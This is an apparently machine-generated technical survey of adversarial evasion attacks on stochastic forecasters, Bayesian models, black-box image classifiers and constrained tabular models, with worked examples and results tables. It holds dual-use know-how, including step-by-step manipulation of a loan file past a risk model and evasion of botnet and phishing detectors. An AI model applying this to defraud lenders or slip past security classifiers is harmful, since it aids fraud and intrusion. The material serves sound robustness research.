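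In the first experiment, the forecaster's expected ten-day return determined whether a share was labelled "buy", "sell" or "uncertain". The attacker tried to force a "buy" or "sell" label, with a target far enough past the threshold to allow for sampling error. At ε = 0.1, the attack with reparametrisation succeeded in 16% more cases than the one with the score-function estimator.

The second experiment attacked a trading strategy that buys the ten shares with the highest predicted returns and sells the ten with the lowest. Without an attack, the strategy earned just under 1% over ten days. Noise of size 0.016, equivalent to changing one price by 1.6%, turned this into a loss. However, the attacker used each share's actual future return to calculate a target that would reverse the ranking. A real manipulator would not know these returns, so the result is closer to a worst case than to a practical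 threat.

The electricity model used 168 hourly measurements of a household's consumption to predict the next 24. The attacker tried to halve the expected consumption 18 hours ahead, or to raise it by half. At ε = 1.0, reparametrisation lowered the forecast by at least 20% for 70% of the samples, and was again stronger than the score-function estimator. Raising forecasts was harder. At ε = 0.8, the median change was about 15% upwards and 20% downwards. Dang-Nhu and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the data, because they did not see it with share prices.

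Reparametrisation fits these experiments well, since the outputs are Gaussian and the attacked statistics are smooth. Their score-function formula has no baseline, so the comparison may overstate the difference between the two approaches. They also list the probability that a price crosses a limit as a useful statistic. Reparametrisation would fail on this probability, but they don't report attacking it.

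The attack also extends to forecasts that depend on a later observation, such as the price on day ten. The program samples sequences as before and weights each by how probable it makes the observation. Reparametrisation differentiates this weighted average directly. The score-function estimator needs the gradient of the log-density given the observation, which may require another round of sampling, so only reparametrisation was implemented. The reparametrisation attack succeeded in about 80% of cases at ε = 0.1.

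### Moving the mean of a Bayesian prediction

A Bayesian model has a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior, rather than the single set of weights in an ordinary network. The posterior represents the uncertainty about the weights that remains after training. To sample a prediction y, the program draws weights γ from the posterior, then draws y from the model with those weights. The resulting distribution of y is the predictive distribution. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) presents one attack on an average over this distribution and another on the whole distribution.

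The first attack picks a quantity g(y), such as y itself or the profit that depends on it, and a target G. It then solves

minimise (E[g(y)] − G)² subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

By the chain rule, the gradient is

2 × (E[g(y)] − G) × ∇E[g(y)].

This is a product of two expectations, and the program has to estimate both. If it uses the same samples for both, the errors in the two estimates are correlated, and their product is a biased estimate of the true product.

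In the N(μ, 1) example, let μ = 3, g(y) = y and G = 4. The true gradient with respect to μ is 2 × (3 − 4) × 1 = −2, so gradient descent should raise μ. If one sample is used for both factors and the second factor is a score-function estimate, the average estimate is +4, and descent moves μ away from the target on average. Sharing L samples between the factors adds 2μ/L to the average estimate. With 50 shared samples the average is −1.88, a small error. Using independent samples for the two factors gives −2 on average, however few samples there are.

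Arce and colleagues draw one batch of samples to estimate E[g(y)] and a fresh batch to estimate its gradient. For the gradient, they use the score-function estimator, with an extra term if g also depends directly on the input. After each step, they project the input back within the noise limit. They point out that reparametrisation would make the gradient simpler and less noisy for linear regression with Gaussian noise.

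### Reshaping the whole predictive distribution

An attacker may also want to change how certain the model appears, for example to make a doubtful forecast look reliable. In the second attack, the attacker specifies a target distribution for y and minimises the target's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the predictive distribution. This divergence is zero when the two are equal and grows as the predictive distribution gives less probability to values that are common under the target.

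With p(y | γ) for the density of y given weights γ, the gradient is

−E over y from the target of [ E[∇p(y | γ)] / E[p(y | γ)] ],

where the inner expectations are over the posterior. Independent batches don't solve the problem here, because the reciprocal of a sample average is biased even on its own. Suppose p(y | γ) is 0.1 for half of the possible weights and 0.3 for the other half. Its mean is 0.2, so the correct reciprocal is 5. Averaging over all possible draws gives these values:

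| Draws of γ per estimate | Average reciprocal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.67 |
| 2 | 5.83 |
| 4 | 5.38 |
| Unlimited | 5 |

Doubling the number of draws shrinks the error but never removes it. Multilevel Monte Carlo, which Arce and colleagues adapt from work on experimental design, removes it by writing the correct value as a sum of corrections: 5 = 6.67 − 0.83 − 0.46 − … Each correction is the change from doubling the number of draws. The program can't add up infinitely many of them, so it picks one at random:

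1. Choose a level ℓ = 0, 1, 2, … with probability ωₗ, which falls as ℓ rises.
2. Draw M₀·2ˡ sets of weights, where M₀ is the number for level 0, and compute the ratio from all of them.
3. If ℓ is above 0, compute the ratio from each half of the draws separately and subtract the average of these two ratios.
4. Divide the result by ωₗ.

The division compensates for how rarely the program chooses a level, so the average over many runs equals the whole sum and the bias disappears. Because both halves use the same draws, much of the random error cancels in the subtraction.

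High levels need many draws but are rarely sampled. Arce and colleagues make ωₗ proportional to 2^(−τℓ), which keeps the expected number of draws finite if τ is above 1. With τ = 1.5, it is about 2.2 times M₀. A larger τ reduces the expected number of draws, but dividing by a smaller ωₗ makes the high levels noisier.

### Results on Bayesian models

They tested both attacks on three public datasets with Bayesian linear regression. The first attack tried to move each prediction to twice the average response in the training data. The second aimed for a Gaussian with twice the mean and four times the variance of the original prediction. The table shows the remaining distance from the target, first as a root-mean-square error of the predicted mean and then as a KL divergence.

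| Dataset | Mean: ε = 0 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 | KL: ε = 0 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 | 20.02 | 11.31 | 8.41 |
| Building energy | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 | 31.51 | 24.44 | 15.84 |
| California housing | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.025 | 4.00 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The housing model is the most vulnerable, since a small change brings almost every prediction near the target. Its KL divergence is slightly higher at ε = 0.5 than at 0.2, although every perturbation allowed at 0.2 is also allowed at 0.5. The difference is within the reported error, but it suggests that the search at ε = 0.5 had stopped making progress.

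Another test used the wine data with a small Bayesian neural network. In this scenario, a winery reports slightly false measurements to a rating agency to raise a wine's expected value from 1.4 to 3. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.5 was enough. With a limit of 0.3, an ℓ2 attack changed all 11 measurements, while an ℓ1 attack changed only six. An attack on the whole distribution with ε = 0.7 raised the probability that the wine's quality exceeds 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9.

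For classification, Arce and colleagues attacked the model's uncertainty about handwritten digits. The model's predictions are normally confident for digits and uncertain for letters, which were not in its training data, so a user could filter out unfamiliar images by their uncertainty. Perturbations of length 0.5 made the predictions for digits so uncertain that the filter became nearly useless. Lowering the uncertainty for letters, so that they passed as familiar images, was harder.

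An attacker cannot increase uncertainty that doesn't depend on the input. In a linear regression on a synthetic dataset of 1,000 points with two unrelated features, most of the predictive variance came from random noise in the data, and the attack could not increase it. The attack did work when the two features had a correlation of about 0.98, because the training data then provided little information about inputs that break that correlation.

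The attacker doesn't always need the exact model. With a different network architecture but the same data, the attack on the wine's expected value did almost as well as with full knowledge. At ε = 0.5, the remaining error was 0.73 for an attacker with a third of the data, 0.43 for one who knew only the seven most informative measurements, and 1.36 for one who knew only the seven least informative. In a separate test on synthetic data, an attacker with neither the training data nor the correct prior could not raise the uncertainty at any noise limit.

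### When the attacker can only query the model

Both gradient estimators require access to the model or a substitute for it. The score-function estimator differentiates the log-density with respect to the input, and reparametrisation differentiates the entire run. An attacker who can only submit inputs and read outputs can do neither. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) instead use natural evolution strategies (NES), which samples random perturbations of the input. NES also works on a classifier whose output is deterministic.

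Let F be the number the attacker can read, such as the probability of the target label. The program draws n random directions uᵢ from a Gaussian, queries the model a small distance σ along each direction and the same distance the opposite way, and computes

∇F ≈ 1/(2nσ) Σ [F(x + δ + σuᵢ) − F(x + δ − σuᵢ)]·uᵢ.

This is also a score-function estimator, but the samples come from the attacker's own noise distribution, whose log-density the attacker knows exactly. It estimates the gradient of F averaged over that noise, which approaches the gradient of F itself as σ shrinks.

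In the linear example with score 10 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, each pair of queries measures the slope along one direction. For u = (1, −0.5), the slope is 1 and the contribution is (1, −0.5). For u = (0.5, 1), the slope is 5.5 and the contribution is (2.75, 5.5). Their average is (1.875, 2.5), which points in the direction of (3, 4) because the two directions are perpendicular and equally long. Random directions usually are not, so more draws are needed for the average to approach the direction of (3, 4).

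Querying in opposite pairs has the same effect as a baseline, because the constant 10 cancels within each pair. With a single query per direction, it would add 10u/σ to each contribution, which is 1,000u at σ = 0.01.

Ilyas and colleagues used the sign of the estimated gradient in projected gradient descent. They attacked an ImageNet classifier with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and a random target label for each image.

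| What the attacker can read | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The first two rows cover 1,000 images and the last covers 100. When the attack sees only the label, F is flat almost everywhere. The attack therefore adds random noise to the image and measures how often the target label still appears. This frequency varies smoothly, but each estimate takes many queries. Ilyas and colleagues report that one commercial image filter costs at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would cost about $22 with full probabilities and $6,500 with labels only.

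If each forecast is an average of independent random samples, subtracting one forecast in a pair from the other does not cancel their sampling errors. Suppose each forecast averages 10,000 samples with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two forecasts then has a standard error of about 0.014. Dividing by 2σ gives an error in the measured slope of about 0.7 at σ = 0.01 and 0.07 at σ = 0.1. A larger σ reduces this error but averages the slope over a wider region around the input.

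## Can a limit on an expected outcome be enforced from samples?

An attacker who must push an average past a threshold with as little noise as possible has to solve

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to E[χ(y)] ≥ t,

where χ(y) is again the chosen statistic of the model's random output and t is the target. Write μ for the true mean of χ(y), so that the violation is t − μ. The program has only χ̄, the average over L draws, whose standard error is σ/√L if a single draw has standard deviation σ. Dang-Nhu and colleagues avoided the constraint by adding a weighted distance from the target to the objective. An attacker who wants to enforce it can penalise the sampled gap or adjust a multiplier, and sampling error affects the two very differently.

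### A squared gap rewards a smaller spread

The average of the squared gap over all possible draws is

E[(χ̄ − t)²] = (μ − t)² + σ²/L.

With σ² = 4 and L = 10, the excess is 0.4. This would do no harm if σ were the same for every perturbation, but a perturbation usually changes the spread of the output as well as its mean. An optimiser can therefore lower the squared gap by making the output less variable. A perturbation whose mean is 0.5 short of the target, with variance 4, scores 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65. Another whose mean is 0.7 short, with variance 1, scores better at 0.49 + 0.1 = 0.59, although its mean is further from the target.

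The same problem is well known in reinforcement learning, where programs square a sampled prediction error. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) derives the corresponding formula and warns that its variance term is "not a harmless constant".

A variant of the linear example shows how much noise this can waste. Let χ(y) have mean 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ and let the target be 10, so the shortest successful perturbation again has length 2 and the multiplier is 0.4. Add a third feature that affects only the spread, with σ = 2(1 − δ₃). The attacker minimises ½‖δ‖² plus ½c times the sampled squared gap, with ten fresh draws at each step. The average objective then has its minimum here:

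| Weight c | δ₃ | Shortfall of the mean | Length of δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.385 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.004 | 2.22 |

Changing the third feature does not affect the mean, so any change to it is wasted. Raising the weight, the usual remedy for a remaining violation, increases this wasted change. Taking more draws reduces it. With c = 10 and 1,000 draws per step, δ₃ is only 0.04.

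Another remedy is to split the draws into two independent batches and multiply their gaps, because the expected value of (χ̄₁ − t)(χ̄₂ − t) is exactly (μ − t)². *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) calls this impractical for recorded data, which rarely contain two independent outcomes of the same situation. An attacker who can rerun the model can draw both batches, as Arce and colleagues did.

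Using two batches doesn't fix a one-sided penalty. If the mean is exactly on target, with σ² = 4 and L = 10, the sampled hinge max(0, t − χ̄) still averages 0.25, because only sample means below the target count. *Single-loop Algorithms for Stochastic Non-convex Optimization with Weakly-Convex Constraints* (2025) notes that inserting the batch average into a hinge penalty gives no guarantee of convergence. Its algorithm instead keeps a running estimate of each constraint function, updates it with every batch, and evaluates the slope of the hinge at that estimate.

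### Dual updates with fresh samples

The multiplier term λ(t − χ̄) is linear in the sampled average, so its own average is exactly λ(t − μ). The variance doesn't appear, and in the example above the average gradient with respect to δ₃ is zero. The dual update becomes

λ ← max(0, λ + η(t − χ̄)).

After updating λ, the program should draw a new batch for the next step on δ. If it reuses the old batch, the same sampling error enters both λ and ∇χ̄, and their product again has the bias of a squared penalty with weight η.

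An unbiased estimate of the violation can still be noisy. In the linear example with exact minimisation over δ, η = 0.02 and a standard error of 0.63 (again σ² = 4 and L = 10), the multiplier averages 0.4, but the mean of χ(y) keeps fluctuating around the target with a standard deviation of 0.37. Any single iterate therefore has about an even chance of falling short. Reducing η to 0.002 lowers the standard deviation to 0.10, but each update then removes only 5% of an existing shortfall instead of 50%.

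Truncating λ at zero brings back some bias. If λ is zero and the mean is exactly on target, the average update is 0.25η instead of zero. This bias hardly matters for the smallest-noise attack, whose multiplier is well above zero at the solution, but it matters more for constraints with slack. Their correct multiplier is zero, while the sampled one is positive on average, so the algorithm gives the constraint slightly too much weight.

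The squared term of an augmented Lagrangian has the same difficulty as the squared penalty. With c = 1 and ten draws, it moves δ₃ to 0.29 in the example, and the perturbation has length 2.02. The multiplier still brings the mean to the target, so here the bias adds some noise but does not leave a violation. This is a reason to keep c moderate and rely mainly on the dual updates to enforce the constraint. *Stochastic Smoothed Primal-Dual Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization with Linear Inequality Constraints* (2025) uses a constant penalty weight and one sampled gradient per iteration, and contrasts this with methods that send the weight to infinity and whose dual updates bring no benefit. Its extension to sampled constraints covers only those that are linear in the variables, which rules out most attacks on neural networks.

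Dual updates computed from samples can also limit quantities other than a mean. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer et al., 2022) uses dual ascent to bound a divergence between the observations an agent receives with and without an attack.

### What "satisfied" can mean

If the attacker reuses the same draws of the random noise ξ throughout the search, a solver can keep the sample mean χ̄ ≥ t to any numerical tolerance, but only for those draws. Since the solver minimises the perturbation, it stops where χ̄ equals t. The true mean is then below t about half the time, or more often if the perturbation has enough freedom to fit those draws.

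Fresh draws remove this fitting, but one fresh average above t is weak evidence, because an attack that falls just short passes nearly half the time. For a stated level of confidence, the attacker can add a margin and require

χ̄ ≥ t + 1.96·σ/√L.

With σ = 1 and L = 100, the margin is 0.196. If sample averages are roughly Gaussian, an attack whose true mean is below t passes at most 2.5% of the time. To have a 97.5% chance of passing, an attack needs a true mean 0.392 above t, which lengthens the perturbation by 4% in the linear example. Halving the margin takes four times as many draws.

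*Stochastic Augmented Lagrangian Framework with Second-Order Convergence Guarantees for Nonconvex Expectation-Constrained Optimization* (Bollapragada and Kumar, 2026) defines two guarantees for algorithms whose final point varies from run to run. A constraint holds in expectation if the size of the true violation, averaged over runs, is within a tolerance. It holds with probability p if at least a share p of runs end within the tolerance. For example, if nine runs in ten end with no violation and the tenth misses by 0.1, both guarantees hold with a tolerance of 0.01 and p = 0.9. If the tenth run misses by 100 instead, the constraint still holds with probability 0.9, but not in expectation, because the average violation is 10.

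They also compare how many samples such guarantees need when the problem isn't convex. For three earlier methods, the bounds grow as the fourth, fifth and sixth powers of 1/tolerance, so halving the tolerance multiplies them by 16, 32 and 64. These methods guarantee only a point where the gradient conditions hold, which may be a saddle point. The augmented Lagrangian method of Bollapragada and Kumar also checks curvature. With equal tolerances for gradient and curvature, its bound grows roughly as the tenth power, so each halving multiplies it by about 1,000. These are worst-case upper bounds, and a typical attack may need far fewer samples. Checking a finished perturbation takes far fewer samples, because the number needed grows only as the square of 1/margin.

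### Choosing the best of many iterates

Many attacks test every iterate and return the shortest perturbation that passes. When the outcome is sampled, this can select a perturbation that passed by chance. Suppose 100 iterates all have a true mean 0.2 below the target, and each check has a standard error of 0.1. Each iterate has a 2.3% chance of passing the check χ̄ ≥ t. If the checks are independent, at least one passes with 90% probability, and the attacker would then report a success even though no perturbation meets the target. The highest of the 100 sample averages exceeds the true mean by 0.25 on average.

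The attacker therefore needs a new batch, drawn after choosing the perturbation. A false success has a 2.3% chance of passing this second check. If the candidate fails and the attacker tests another, the selection problem returns. A simple correction is to divide the permitted error among the planned checks. To test ten candidates with a total error of 2.5%, the attacker allows each check an error of 0.25%, which raises the margin from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors.

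### Averages, probabilities and single draws

The constraint E[χ(y)] ≥ t does not guarantee that any given draw reaches t. If χ(y) is Gaussian with mean t and standard deviation σ, half of the draws fall below t. For 95% of them to reach t, the mean must be 1.645σ higher, and no finite mean makes every draw reach it. Similarly, limiting average noise to an expected distance of 0.1 allows a distance of 1 from one viewpoint in ten if the other nine show no change.

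The dual update also handles a limit on the probability of violation, using a statistic that is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. However, ordinary reparametrisation can't provide the gradient for this statistic. An attacker needs 299 draws with no violations to show with 95% confidence that the probability of violation is below 1%.

Defenders face the same choice. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents training under a probability limit as a middle course between ordinary and adversarial training. The network is allowed to fail on a small share of perturbations. On CIFAR-10, this approach beat all the other methods in the comparison by six percentage points when the test was to withstand 99% of the points within an ℓ∞ limit.

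### Random viewpoints

Attacks on physical objects have an expected value in both the objective and the noise limit, because a camera may see the object from any angle and in any light. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call their method Expectation over Transformation. With r for a random transformation, such as rendering a textured object from a random viewpoint, they state the problem as

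maximise E[log P(target label | r(x + δ))] subject to E[d(r(x + δ), r(x))] < ε,

with all pixels in their valid range. The distance d compares the two transformed images, since a viewer sees the rendered object and not the flat texture. It is the ℓ2 distance in LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match perceived differences.

In practice, Athalye and colleagues replaced the constraint with a weighted term and maximised

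E[log P(target label | r(x + δ)) − λ·d(r(x + δ), r(x))].

This is a fixed weighted sum, because λ stays fixed during each run, although they call it a Lagrangian relaxation. Both terms are plain averages, so sampled gradients are unbiased and the squared-gap problem doesn't arise. However, λ isn't connected to the limit ε, as it would have been with a dual update on the sampled distances.

For 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they used one fixed λ and drew new rotations, scalings, brightness changes and noise at each step. On average, the classifier gave the target label for 96.4% of 1,000 random transformations of each adversarial image. For three-dimensional objects, they paired each of ten models with 20 random target labels and tried four values of λ per pair. Each step took an average across 40 rendered views. Because rendering is slow, they reused up to 32 views from the previous step.

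From the four results, they chose the one with the smallest λ that gave the target label in more than 90 of 100 held-out views. An attacker who wanted the least visible change would choose the largest λ that passed, since λ multiplies the distance. In the final test, on another 100 random views per object, the average success rate was 83.4%.

Part of the gap may come from the selection. A texture with a true success rate of 85% has a 5.5% chance of passing the 90% check, and the chance that at least one of four such textures passes is 20% if their checks are independent. But selection can explain only a few points of the gap. The success rates had a standard deviation of 21.7 points and a long tail of weak results, so probably no λ passed the check for some pairs.

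Athalye and colleagues also printed two of the objects and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of its photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59%. They took the photographs while walking around the objects, so the photographs are not random draws from a known distribution, and a standard error would not describe the uncertainty in these percentages. The method gives no guarantee for viewpoints outside the distribution the attacker chose.

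### Robust training with sampled perturbations

A limit on every draw can be turned into a limit on an average if the program may choose the distribution of the draws. Robey and four colleagues used this idea in 2021 to train robust classifiers. They minimise the worst-case loss, averaged over the data, subject to a hard constraint that the average loss on unaltered inputs is at most ρ. Their approach is called semi-infinite constrained learning, because it treats the worst case as infinitely many constraints on finitely many network weights:

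1. Define the worst-case loss on an input as the smallest number u such that the loss at every allowed δ is at most u. This gives one constraint per perturbation.
2. Give each constraint a multiplier. At the solution, the multipliers are non-negative and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over perturbations.
3. Replace the worst-case loss with the highest expected loss that such a distribution can produce.

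If the distribution over perturbations isn't allowed to be too concentrated, the one with the highest expected loss has a density proportional to max(0, loss − m) for some threshold m. Suppose there are only three perturbations, with losses of 1, 2 and 5. With m = 0, their probabilities are 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8, and the expected loss is 3.75. With m = 1, the expected loss is 4.4. With m = 2, the worst perturbation has all the probability and the expected loss is 5. Robey uses m = 0 because the threshold is unknown and a truncated distribution is hard to sample from. The method therefore trains on strong perturbations, but not only on the worst one, even in theory.

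To draw from this distribution, the program uses Langevin sampling, which adds random noise to gradient steps so that the iterates spread over the distribution and don't settle at one maximum. Each step is

δ ← projection of δ + α·sign(∇log loss + random noise).

Without the random noise this is a PGD step, since the loss and its logarithm rise in the same directions. The program then updates the network on the loss at the sampled perturbations plus ν times the loss on unaltered inputs. After each pass through the data, it applies the dual update

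ν ← max(0, ν + η(average loss on unaltered inputs − ρ)).

In a run with ρ = 0.7, the multiplier ν rose while the constraint was violated and fell once it was satisfied. The lower ν left more weight on the robust loss.

The update enforces the limit ρ on the training data. The theory shows that the loss can exceed ρ on new data by at most the largest difference between a training average and the true average, which shrinks as the training set grows. It also shows that the objective is close to its best possible value. The proof assumes that the loss is convex in the network's outputs, that the network can closely imitate a mixture of any two networks, that some network satisfies the constraint with a margin, and that training averages converge to true averages for all networks at once. It covers exact solutions of the training problem, which gradient descent on a deep network isn't guaranteed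 to find.

The assumption about training averages covers every network, including one trained with a fixed penalty weight, so that network's loss on unaltered inputs would carry over to new data just as well as a constrained network's. This counts against Robey's argument that a fixed penalty has a guarantee only for the weighted sum and not for each loss separately. The difference is that training with a fixed weight does not target a particular ρ.

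The table compares results on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. TRADES and MART are earlier methods that add a penalty with a fixed weight. The last three rows use the Langevin method without the dual update. Robust accuracy is measured under a 20-step PGD attack, a weaker test than AutoAttack.

| Training method | Accuracy, unaltered inputs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.8% | 48.1% |
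| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| MART | 78.9% | 49.8% |
| Dual updates, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| Dual updates, ρ = 0.7 | 85.3% | 50.3% |
| Dual updates, ρ = 1.1 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| Fixed ν = 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| Fixed ν = 0.5 | 86.5% | 46.8% |
| Fixed ν = 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |

With ρ = 0.7, the dual method beats PGD, TRADES and MART on both measures, and it takes about as long per pass through the data as TRADES. Robey concludes from the fixed-weight runs that the strong robust accuracy depends on updating ν during training. The results only partly support this, because a fixed weight of 0.1 does better on both measures than dual updates with ρ = 0.5. Robust accuracy also rises as the fixed weight falls, and 0.1 was the smallest of the ten weights tested, so a smaller one might have matched the other dual runs too.

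## What if the input must obey rules that link its features?

A small change to a record in a table can make it invalid, whereas any small change to a photograph that keeps its pixels in range gives another valid photograph. In a loan record, for example, open accounts cannot exceed total accounts, the term is either 36 or 60 months, and the monthly payment follows from the amount, the rate and the term. A norm measures only how far a record has moved, not whether it still obeys these rules. Raising the number of open accounts from 10 to 11 is a small change, but it makes the record impossible if it lists 10 accounts in total.

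Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, give the payment rule for records from the online lender Lending Club. With L for the amount, R for the monthly rate and T for the number of months, it is

payment = L·R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1).

### One loan file, step by step

Take an invented loan of $12,000 at 1% a month over 36 months. The formula gives a payment of $398.57, or 3.32 cents per dollar borrowed. Suppose the lender's model computes a risk score

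s = P + 0.1A − 5,

where P is the payment in hundreds of dollars and A the amount in thousands, and rejects the file if s is above zero. This file scores 0.186, so the model rejects it. The attacker can change P and A but not the rate or the term.

A gradient step of size 0.2 lowers P by 0.2 and A by 0.02. The score falls to −0.016 and the model accepts the file, but the stated payment is now $19.34 less than the formula requires. A repair step recomputes the payment from the amount, which makes the file valid but raises the score to 0.177, so the model rejects it again.

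Adding a penalty on the gap between the stated and correct payments changes the search direction. While the payment is too low, the penalty's upward push on it exactly cancels the score's downward push, and both push the amount down. Six more steps of size 0.2 therefore leave the payment at $378.57 and lower the amount to $11,461. The remaining gap is $2.11, which repair closes without undoing the attack. A seventh step would overshoot by $0.76.

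| Stage | Amount | Stated payment | Correct payment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | $12,000 | $398.57 | $398.57 | 0.186 |
| Unconstrained step | $11,980 | $378.57 | $397.91 | −0.016 |
| The same, repaired | $11,980 | $397.91 | $397.91 | 0.177 |
| Six more steps with a penalty | $11,461 | $378.57 | $380.68 | −0.068 |
| The same, repaired | $11,461 | $380.68 | $380.68 | −0.047 |

The rule also forces the attack to use a larger perturbation. In these units, the shortest perturbation that brings the score to zero has length 0.185 without the rule and 0.453 with it. At a noise limit of 0.3, an attack can succeed, but only by breaking the rule.

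Repairing adversarial examples to obey the rules can undo attacks on real models too. Simonetto and colleagues attacked a network that detects botnet traffic. Plain PGD changed the network's prediction for every record, but none of the altered records were valid. They then used a mathematical solver to find a valid record near each altered one. The solver succeeded every time, but the network classified all the repaired records correctly.

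Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) saw a partial version of this in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*. Their traffic records store each category as a row of 0s with a single 1. Two attacks that ignored this format reached their target label on every record, but they put values as high as 247,739 in columns that should hold only 0 or 1. Rounding the integer fields and keeping one category per field after the attacks cut the success rates to 48.3% and 12.2%.

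### Turning rules into violation functions

A search needs to know how badly a record breaks a rule. Simonetto and colleagues translate each rule into a function that is zero when the rule holds and positive otherwise:

| Rule | Violation |
|---|---|
| a = b | \|a − b\| |
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + a tiny constant) |
| both of two rules | the sum of their violations |
| at least one of two rules | the smaller of their violations |

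For example, "the term is 36 or 60 months, and open accounts do not exceed total accounts" becomes

min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open − total).

If the term must be 36 or 60 months and open accounts can't exceed total accounts, a file with a term of 40 months and 12 open accounts out of 10 has a violation of 4 + 2 = 6. The choice between two terms makes the violation function non-convex. Between 36 and 60 months, the violation rises to 12 before it falls, so a gradient search tends to stay at the term where it started. Fixed fields and simple ranges need no violation function, because the program can leave fixed fields unchanged and clip other values to their ranges.

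### Four ways to search

**CPGD**, from the 2021 paper, runs PGD on the model's loss minus the total rule violation. Each rule has a fixed weight of 1, which may be too small to enforce the rule exactly, as with the hinge. A repair step handles rules that the gradient can't enforce.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, NeurIPS 2024) introduces **CAPGD**, which keeps the penalty but takes its step-size rule and momentum from Auto-PGD. It starts once from the original record and once from a random point within the noise limit. After each step, it fixes any broken rule of the form "field = expression" by setting the field to the expression's value. This can break other rules or exceed the noise limit, which the next projection corrects.

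**MOEVA**, also from 2021, is an evolutionary search that uses the model's output but not its gradients, so it also works on decision trees. It starts with copies of the original record, which satisfy every rule. In each generation it combines pairs of records, changes some fields at random, and selects survivors on three objectives: the model's probability for the original class, the distance from the original record, and the total rule violation. It favors records for which no other record is at least as good on all three objectives and better on at least one. Because MOEVA never adds the objectives together, it needs no penalty weight.

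**CAA** runs CAPGD first and then MOEVA on the records where CAPGD failed. It counts an attack as successful only if the final record satisfies every rule, stays within the noise limit and the model misclassifies it. This check makes the rules hard constraints on reported successes, even though the gradient search treats most of them as soft.

### The 2024 comparison

Simonetto and colleagues tested these attacks on four datasets and five neural networks designed for tabular data (TabTransformer, RLN, VIME, STG and TabNet). The ℓ2 noise limit was 0.5. They attacked only records of the class that an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing addresses or rejected loans, and counted invalid results as failed attacks. The table gives the robust accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five networks.

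| Dataset | Features | Linking rules | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL (phishing) | 63 | 14 | 93.4 | 91.4 | 34.3 | 34.8 | 27.6 |
| LCLD (loans) | 28 | 10 | 67.7 | 67.7 | 18.3 | 18.4 | 12.9 |
| WIDS (intensive care) | 186 | 30 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 47.3 | 53.8 | 45.2 |
| CTU (botnet traffic) | 756 | 360 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 |

The next table shows how often CAA found a valid attack on a record the network had classified correctly, and the average run time in seconds.

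| Dataset | Valid attacks, CAA | CAPGD time | MOEVA time | CAA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 70% | 3 | 95 | 44 |
| LCLD | 81% | 3 | 70 | 37 |
| WIDS | 41% | 3 | 61 | 45 |
| CTU | 32% | 6 | 113 | 128 |

Results differ more between networks than the averages show. On the loan data, CAA left RLN with a robust accuracy of 0% and STG with 53.6%. The STG result is also the only case where another attack did better than CAA. BF*, a slower graph search, reduced robust accuracy to 53.0%.

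CPGD's poor results may be due more to its step size than to its penalty. With the ten iterations used here, the step size starts at a tenth of the noise limit and shrinks tenfold at every iteration, so steps along gradients of unit length add up to only 11% of the limit. In 2021, CPGD found valid attacks on 9.85% of loan records, compared with 97.48% for MOEVA.

Repair made the CAPGD attack stronger on the loan data, where removing the repair step raised TabNet's robust accuracy from 6.3% to 30.4% and VIME's from 2.6% to 17.9%. Repair made almost no difference on the other datasets, probably because few of their rules define one field by a formula.

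CAPGD failed completely on the botnet data. To find out why, Simonetto and colleagues enforced only some of the 360 rules. Two of the rules each equate two sums of packet counts and involve 90 features. Either one alone stopped CAPGD on all five networks. The repair step cannot help, because neither side of the equation is a single field. With only the 34 rules that limit the bytes per packet, CAPGD reduced VIME's robust accuracy from 95.1% to 0%. STG's stayed at 95.3% whichever group of rules they enforced, so the rules alone do not explain its resistance.

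On this dataset, running MOEVA for 1,000 generations instead of 100 brought the robust accuracy of RLN and VIME close to 0%. But more generations can also weaken the attack. On the loan data, they raised TabTransformer's robust accuracy under CAA from 7.9% to 10.5%, because MOEVA returns only its last generation and may have discarded a valid attack found earlier. A population ten times larger removed this effect but took 3.4 times as long.

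### Later results on the same data

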